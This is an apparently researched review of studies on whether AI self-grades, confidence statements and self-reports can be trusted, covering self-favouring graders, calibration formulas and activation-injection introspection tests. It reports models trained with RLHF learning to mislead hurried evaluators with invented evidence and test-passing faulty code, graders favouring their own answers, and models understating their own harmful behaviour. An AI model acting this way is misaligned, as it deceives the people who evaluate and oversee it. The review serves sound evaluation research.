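Self-grading is closer to ordinary marking, because other graders can judge the same answer. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had five language models answer 3,800 single-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians and nine language models, including the five that had written the answers, then marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained. All the graders could see a reference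 answer as guidance.

Philipp and colleagues measured self-favouring as the share of a model's answers that the model itself marked correct, minus the average share that models from other families marked correct. Four of the five models marked more of their own answers correct than the other families did, by 7.91 to 16.29 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked 4.42 points fewer correct. Models also favoured answers from others in their family in five of six comparisons, by 4.00 to 11.54 points.

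Differences this large could change a ranking. The physicians graded 66.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers as correct and 56.6% of GPT-5 Nano's, a gap of 9.4 points. The two models' order could have reversed if GPT-5 Nano had graded itself with a bias near the top of the range while a neutral judge graded Gemini 2.5 Flash.

But the measure doesn't separate self-favouring from general leniency. Suppose a model marks 60% of its own answers correct and models from other families mark 50% of them correct, giving it a self-favouring score of +10 points. If it also marks everyone else's answers 10 points too generously, it is just a lenient grader. Philipp and colleagues could check this with their existing data by subtracting each model's generosity towards unrelated models from its generosity towards itself.

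A model may also approve its own mistake by repeating the misconception that caused it. The reference answer should have prevented some of these errors, but graders had instructions to use it for orientation, not as a marking key.

Here, the models' self-grades were compared with grades from other language models rather than from the physicians. If those other models were too harsh on an answer, the model that wrote it would look biased even if it had graded itself accurately. The physicians reached a majority verdict on 98% of the answers, so it would be easy to compare self-grades directly with expert grades. That would show how often each model approved its own wrong answers, which a clinic needs to know before it relies on a model to check its own work.

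### Self-grading with a strict rubric

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no self-favouring in a study of 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, and each model at each level then graded all the answers three times. The rubric included the official answer, if the examiners had published one, and often criteria with defined score levels.

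| Grader | Average for GPT-5.6 Luna's answers | Average for Claude Sonnet 5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Scores are fractions of full marks. Only Luna scored the other model's answers higher than its own, although Lin writes that both models did so slightly, if anything. Sonnet scored its own answers 0.003 higher. Averaged over the two graders, a model's own answers scored about 0.005 lower than the other's, which is close to zero. This comparison handles leniency better than Philipp and colleagues' measure, because Luna's more lenient grading raises both numbers in its row.

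Graders seem to have been consistent mainly because they had the official answer. For 12 of the questions, Lin removed the criteria and score levels but kept the official answer, and the ICC between graders was 0.888, compared with 0.880 for the full rubric. When Lin also removed the official answer, the ICC fell to 0.628 and average scores rose by 0.074. The comparison between the two models' answers used the full rubric, so it doesn't show whether self-favouring would appear without one.

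It is too early to conclude that a strict rubric cures self-favouring. Lin's models were newer than most of those in the German study, and their answers were much better. Their scores averaged near 0.87, which left less room for inflation than in a test where two of the five models got fewer than 20% of the questions right. Lin also used only one model from each family. No human examiner marked the answers, so both models could have made the same mistakes. The best test would have the same models grade the same answers with and without the official answer, and have experts grade them too.

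### Confidence

The German study also let graders decline to judge, a crude way of stating low confidence. Physicians did so more often as questions became harder, with the median physician abstaining on 2.68% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.74% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine language models abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers overall, and two of those seven, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained.

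This doesn't prove that the models were overconfident. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 87.8% of answers. A typical physician agreed with the majority of the other nine on 88.3%, not counting abstentions, so the model was about as accurate by this standard. But about one in eight of its verdicts differed from the majority's, and its output gave no indication of which ones a supervisor should check.

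More abstention wouldn't necessarily help. Gemma 3 4B abstained most often, on 6.41% of answers, but it did so almost as often on easy questions as on hard ones, and it agreed least with the physicians. Abstaining is useful only if a model does it mainly on answers it would otherwise misjudge. Philipp and colleagues note that they can't tell from abstention rates whether models do this.

The instructions may also have discouraged abstention. They told the models to act as medical experts and to abstain only if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, so abstaining contradicted the role they were given. Asking for a probability would avoid this conflict and give researchers more to check. If a model is 90% confident in each of 200 verdicts, about 180 should be correct.

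## Whether a consensus of raters can calibrate AI self-reports

Suppose a clinic wants to know how cautious a new chatbot is. Nobody has rated this chatbot, but people have rated 25 others, and all 26 have answered the same questionnaire about their habits. The clinic could use the 25 rated chatbots to fit a formula that predicts ratings from questionnaire scores, then apply it to the new chatbot. It could instead check which self-reports usually match the ratings and rely only on those. Or the developer could train the chatbot to answer the questionnaire about itself as raters would.

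The formula is the easiest of these to test, because one number, the correlation between self-reports and ratings, limits how much it can achieve.

### Correcting a self-report with a formula

With r for that correlation, and SD for the standard deviation across models, the best straight-line formula is

expected rating = average rating + r × (SD of ratings / SD of self-reports) × (self-report − average self-report)

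If every model describes itself as half a point more cautious than raters find it, the formula removes that error completely. It is much less effective at predicting how ratings differ between models. It accounts for a share r² of the variance in the ratings, and the typical remaining error is √(1 − r²) times the error from guessing the average rating for every model.

| Correlation | Variance removed | Typical error narrows by |
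|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (Contreras's average over five qualities) | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.40 (verbosity) | 16% | 8% |
| 0.71 (verbosity, corrected for noise in the ratings) | 50% | 30% |
| 0.87 | 76% | 51% |

For example, suppose raters score wordiness from 1 to 5, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across models. A new chatbot describes itself as one standard deviation wordier than average. If self-reports and ratings correlate at 0.40, the formula predicts a rating of 3.2, with a typical error of 0.46, compared with 0.50 from predicting the average for every model. If they correlate at 0.09, it predicts 3.05, and the error is almost the same as from predicting the average. When the correlation is weak, the formula predicts a rating close to the average for nearly every model.

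These figures also assume that researchers know the correlation exactly. In practice they have to fit the line to the models they have, which adds error. If the scores are normally distributed, a line fitted to 25 models predicts a new model better than the plain average does only if the true correlation is above about 0.21. At 0.09, the clinic would predict slightly better by ignoring the questionnaire and using the average.

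### What a self-report is worth in ratings

The clinic could also pay people to rate the new chatbot. With enough ratings, it would no longer need the self-report. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of ratings that would be as informative as the self-report. It can be applied here because Contreras reports how reliable the ratings were for each quality, with a median of 37 ratings per model.

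| Quality | Correlation with self-report, corrected for noise | Ratings that would be equally informative |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.71 | About 80 |
| Responsiveness | 0.26 | About 3 |
| Boldness | 0.14 | Fewer than 1 |

For deference and guardedness the correlations were slightly negative, and even if a formula reversed them, each self-report would be worth no more than three ratings. Contreras paid crowd workers $2.50 for a session of six answers, or about 42 cents a rating. At that rate, the self-report of responsiveness is worth about $1.25 and the self-report of verbosity about $35, although the correlation for verbosity is so uncertain that its self-report could be worth nothing.

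Expert ratings cost more. At the $9.17 per rating that the doctors in Rwanda received, 80 ratings would cost over $700. But Contreras's raters were crowd workers, so we can't tell from the data whether any self-report predicts what experts would say.

A self-report could still be useful where ratings don't exist, for example on the day a new model comes out or in situations too rare or dangerous to stage. For the formula to work there, the consensus must be reliable and valid. It must also be independent of the self-report, or the two could agree for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. The relation between self-reports and ratings must also be the same for rated and unrated systems and situations.

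### Reliability and independence

Reliability is the easiest condition to meet, because averaging more crowd ratings reduces the noise and costs little. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the reliability of Contreras's averages to 0.8 would take about 330 ratings per model for verbosity and deference, the two least reliable qualities, and about 90 for guardedness, the most reliable. At crowd-work rates, 330 ratings cost under $140. However, more ratings of the same 20 prompts wouldn't show how a model behaves on other prompts.

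Independence fails most obviously when the raters are language models, whose ratings may reflect the same notion of a good assistant as the chatbot's self-reports. A formula fitted to those ratings could then look accurate without predicting what the clinic's patients will see, as Contreras's results for responsiveness suggest. For verbosity, the LLM judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words in the answers, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A formula fitted to the judges would therefore largely predict word counts, which a computer can calculate from a few sample answers.

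Human raters can also be swayed by the self-reports they are meant to check. An answer that begins "I'm confident that" contains a self-report, and a rater who is influenced by it will appear to confirm it. Researchers should keep the AI's questionnaire answers from raters and, ideally, have them rate some answers with the statements of confidence removed.

### Raters whom wrong answers convince

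A large, independent panel can still be wrong, and the AI's training can make this more likely. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people, or an automatic stand-in for them, would rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

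The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes.

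| Task and reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on general user preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Reading, reward based on ratings for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% |

The outputs were correct hardly more often than before. On the reading task, models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote among them would probably have been worse than a single evaluator.

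The time limit must have contributed to the evaluators' errors. A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so they would have had to read over 1,200 words a minute to finish it. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so a consensus of similar people with enough time was good enough to expose the hurried evaluators' errors.

The models had only about seven billion parameters and are long out of date, but OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that the problem also occurs outside small experiments.

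A formula fitted to ratings from misled raters would make some self-reports less accurate. Suppose a model correctly reports that an answer is probably wrong, but raters approve of the answer because it is well argued. The formula would raise the model's stated confidence as if it had been too low. To detect this, researchers can include answers they know to be right or wrong among those the panel rates, and fit the formula only if the panel can tell them apart.

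### Whether the relation holds for other systems and situations

The last condition is the hardest to meet. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' agreement with self-descriptive statements to their choices in scenarios written from those same statements. Even with such close matching, a model's self-report often failed to predict how its behaviour ranked among the other models'.

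In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model can predict in which situations it will behave badly. They ran nine behavioural tests, including tests for demographic bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools, on 12 models or model versions from six companies. In the sycophancy test, for instance, they measured how often a model dropped a correct answer in each exam subject when the user objected. They fixed their main claims in advance and scored the predictions on situations they had held back.

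| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer to the same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
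| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The best predictor of where a model would misbehave was where other models had misbehaved, and this prediction doesn't require asking the model anything. After controlling for other models' behaviour, direct self-report added nothing detectable (a partial correlation of 0.04, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.14). Answers from models that had seen the test items added a little (0.12).

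Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe AI assistants in general rather than themselves. The comparison with questions about AI agents in general supports this well, since removing "you" from the question didn't make the answers less accurate. Also, when a model had seen the items, its answers about itself matched its own behaviour (a correlation of 0.27) only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.25).

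But other models' behaviour is a limited substitute for self-reports because it gives almost the same forecast for every model, so it can't show which of two chatbots is safer. On two tests of whether AI agents follow the policies they work under, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, and other models' behaviour predicted it poorly (−0.09 and 0.38). A good self-report would have been most useful on those tests, but the direct self-reports scored 0.01 and 0.08.

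The same study found one error that a formula could correct. On tests where a high rate meant harm, models' estimates of their own rates were on average 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a developer could reduce the bias by asking models about AI agents in general, without collecting any ratings.

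### The effect of putting the questionnaire in the same conversation

A model's self-reports can match its behaviour quite well in one conversation and not at all in the next. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards specific tasks, then gave them the tasks. They tested each model under about 54 variations of the settings and instructions and calculated how closely its behaviour followed its self-reports across them.

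| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to other people's wrong answers | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Making stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

If a model has just written that it intends not to give in to others, that statement is still in the conversation when the task begins and may influence what the model does. This seems to explain the whole correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour when it comes to giving in. The answers stayed fairly similar between conversations, but the behaviour didn't. Only the last column is relevant to a clinic, because patients won't be using a chatbot that has just filled in a questionnaire.

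The self-reports in the bottom row could still be useful. Models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias consistently made more stereotyped associations. Taking such a self-report at face value would mislead the clinic, but a formula could reverse it. If the correlation of −0.66 is stable, this would reduce the typical error by about a quarter.

But such a formula would have to be fitted separately for each model. In the confidence task, where the average correlation within one conversation was 0.67, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was −0.73. A formula fitted to the other models would have adjusted its self-reports in the wrong direction. Fitting a formula for each model also requires measuring that model's behaviour first, which self-reports were supposed to make unnecessary.

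### Choosing which self-reports to trust

A clinic could use ratings to decide which self-reports to believe, instead of correcting all of them. Based on Contreras's figures, it might accept models' self-reports about wordiness but disregard those about caution.

Choosing the self-report with the highest correlation overstates how well it tracks the ratings. If none of the five self-reports were related to the ratings, and the five were independent of each other, the highest correlation among 25 models would still reach 0.40 about 11% of the time. Researchers would have to confirm the result for the chosen self-report on new models before anyone relied on it.

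The clinic could also choose by model. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations, of 0.65 and 0.66. But accuracy on one questionnaire may not extend to another. Blandfort and Pawar also asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure. It answered 0% for every exam subject, although it gave in often in some subjects and rarely in others.

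It may be better to treat admissions and denials differently. Models tend to understate their own harmful behaviour, so a denial provides little reassurance, while an admission goes against the usual bias and may deserve a closer look. This is only an inference from the average bias, and to test it researchers would have to check how often admissions and denials each turn out to be true.

### Training a model to predict its ratings

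A developer could also train a model on its own answers and their ratings until it reports what raters would say. Training can teach models to predict some of their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models on 30,000 examples of how they would respond to various prompts, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting its responses to new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The questions were simple, such as whether its answer would be an even number.

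When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting it. But the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they had been before. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that would change the model again. Models trained on rates for whole situations didn't get better at predicting their responses to specific items, and the improvement didn't carry over broadly to other tests.

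*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to judge claims about how their own answers would change if the prompt were different. Both improved a lot, even on prompts from a source they hadn't trained on. But each model predicted the other's behaviour just as well when trained on the same data about it. A developer who has the ratings could therefore train a separate model, in effect an LLM judge, to forecast them instead of training the chatbot.

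Training a model to agree with its raters also trains it to repeat their mistakes. If raters approve of an answer that confidently gives the wrong dose of a drug, the model's report that "raters would approve of this" is accurate. The model gets no reward for warning about the dose, and may lose reward for doing so. Because training produced the model's agreement with raters, that agreement is no longer evidence that either is right.

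Developers can limit the damage by having the model report separately on whether raters would approve of an answer and whether the answer is correct, and by training the second report only on questions with known answers. Experts could then check answers where the two reports differ, since these may look better than they are.

### Claims that observers can't check

Raters can judge whether an answer is long, but they can't see whether a model was "uncertain" or "thinking about" something while it wrote. If ten raters find a model's report of such a state convincing, they have judged its style rather than its accuracy. To check these reports, researchers have looked for other evidence that a model knows something about itself that observers don't.

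How much raters require of a self-report depends on how they define introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a fairly undemanding definition, under which a self-report must draw on the model's internal activity at the time to give insight into its inner workings. In one of their examples, a model correctly inferred its temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words) from a sentence it had just written.

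Song and colleagues replied in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that a model with real access to its own state should report that state more accurately than another model that reads the same sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the reports in their experiments followed the style of the text. A model that had to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever its actual temperature was, and any reader of the sentence might have made the same guess.

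Binder and colleagues had already used this kind of comparison. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. But models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as stories, which are closer to what a clinic would ask about.

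*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to the 17-point result because the second model may have been at a disadvantage simply because models with different training may find different things easy to predict, whether or not they can introspect. The paper also tested models without special training, comparing their statements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.

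Newer evidence also supports special access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than outside models' explanations did, even when the outside models were stronger. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have some special access to their own tendencies, though the ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed, which is fair. Most of the positive results concern single responses, which a model could predict without knowing its general habits.

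### Planting a state and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described a more direct test. He recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) for a passage in capitals and for an ordinary one. The difference between the two is a pattern that represents capitals or shouting. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

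With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to notice one. The models often answered before the injected concept had affected their text, so in those cases they couldn't have worked out the answer from what they had written. Lindsey cautions that the ability is highly unreliable and that other details in the models' reports may be invented.

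Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two very large open models with 821 concepts. At the best internal layer tested, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections, counting only coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. "Apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect something unusual without identifying what it is.

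Some of the apparent detection also reflects a tendency to agree. At one setting, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials with an injection, and it said yes in 16.3% when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same setting, it claimed to detect injections more often than it agreed to either of these claims, so the tendency explains only part of the effect.

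Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even this detection is introspection. When they pushed models towards a concept through the prompt alone, four open models often still reported an injection. The models seem to have detected that something was odd, not that someone had altered their internal state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable. It identifies internal components that influence whether and where a model reports a change, and interprets them as a simple form of self-monitoring.

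The least encouraging result comes from smaller models. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and compared their reports with those from sham trials, in which nothing had changed. The reports scored 50.07% at distinguishing real changes from shams, and guessing would score 50%. This result may differ from Lederman and Mahowald's because of the size of the models or the kind and strength of the changes.

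Yet the activations did contain information about the changes, since a simple classifier that read them detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in two of the models. A model trained on the task identified all 100 real changes and all 100 shams in a test with new patterns. Researchers who plant an internal state know the correct report, as they would know the correct answer to an exam question, and can train models towards it without raters.

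That method works only for states that researchers know how to plant. A model that accurately reports an injected pattern may still be inaccurate when it reports distress or motives. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests checking whether a model uses the same internal computation to make a decision and to report on it. This check might eventually extend the method to states that arise naturally.

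### Confidence on questions with known answers

Calibration works much better for reports of confidence, because developers can check them against correct answers instead of a consensus of raters. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in 200 answers and 160 of them are correct. Then when it reports 90% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 85%. A developer can display 80% whenever the model reports 90%, adjust the other confidence levels in the same way, and check the result on new questions.

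When a model writes "I am uncertain", the statement is useful if the model's answers are wrong more often when it writes this, whether or not it has any insight into itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the model may only be copying how people write in similar contexts, which could well be true, but the statement can be useful even then.

Calibration can't add information that the stated confidence lacks. If the model reports 90% for every answer, correcting that to 80% is right on average but doesn't help a nurse find the 40 wrong answers. So researchers also need to check whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. A numerical confidence rating may carry more information than a yes or no. One of Ferrara's models always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, but its confidence was usually lower when something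 had, and this separated real changes from shams with a score of 64.7%.

Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own accuracy in different exam subjects. The correlation between predicted and real accuracy was 0.06, rising to 0.43 when the models could see the questions. Other models' accuracy was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83, because models mostly do badly in the same subjects. To forecast how well a new model will handle pharmacology, a developer should look at how earlier models did.

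A correction fitted to exam questions may also fail on patients' questions, which are vaguer and often leave out information. Many of those questions have no answer key, so researchers must again rely on experts who disagree with one another. They can reduce the problem by starting with questions that have a checkable answer, such as a drug dose or a drug interaction, and giving experts enough time to look it up.

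### An experiment that would settle the matter

A proper test of the formula would predict ratings for models not used to fit it. Researchers could collect about 50 models, the number Contreras calculates is needed to confirm a correlation of 0.40. They would fit the formula to the models from all developers but one, predict the ratings for that developer's models, and repeat this for each developer. Holding out one model at a time would be too easy a test, because models from the same developer resemble each other.

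Before collecting data, the researchers would publish two sets of prompts, each giving the models several clear chances to show caution, flattery and the other habits. They would fit the formula to ratings on the first set and test it on the second. Each model would answer the questionnaire in separate conversations, once as statements to agree or disagree with and once as scenarios, because these formats gave unrelated results in Contreras's study.

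Crowd workers can rate wordiness, but clinicians should judge caution in medical answers. Two panels from different hospitals would rate separate samples of answers without knowing which model wrote each answer or what the models reported about themselves. One panel's ratings would be used to fit the formula and the other's to test it. Some answers would contain known errors, to show whether the panels can be misled. If clinicians were as reliable as Contreras's crowd workers were on guardedness, each panel would need about 90 ratings per model. At $9.17 per rating, each panel would cost about $41,000.

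The formula should have to beat three simpler forecasts: the average rating of the other models, answers to the same questionnaire about AI assistants in general, and five ratings of the new model itself. The researchers should also state in advance how much improvement would be useful. If they required the typical error to be at least 10% smaller than with the average rating, the self-reports would need a correlation of about 0.44.

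With 50 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.44 would run from about 0.18 to 0.64. The experiment could show that self-reports carry some information about a new model, but might not show whether they carry enough. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 250 models, and even 250 might be too few because so many would come from the same few developers.
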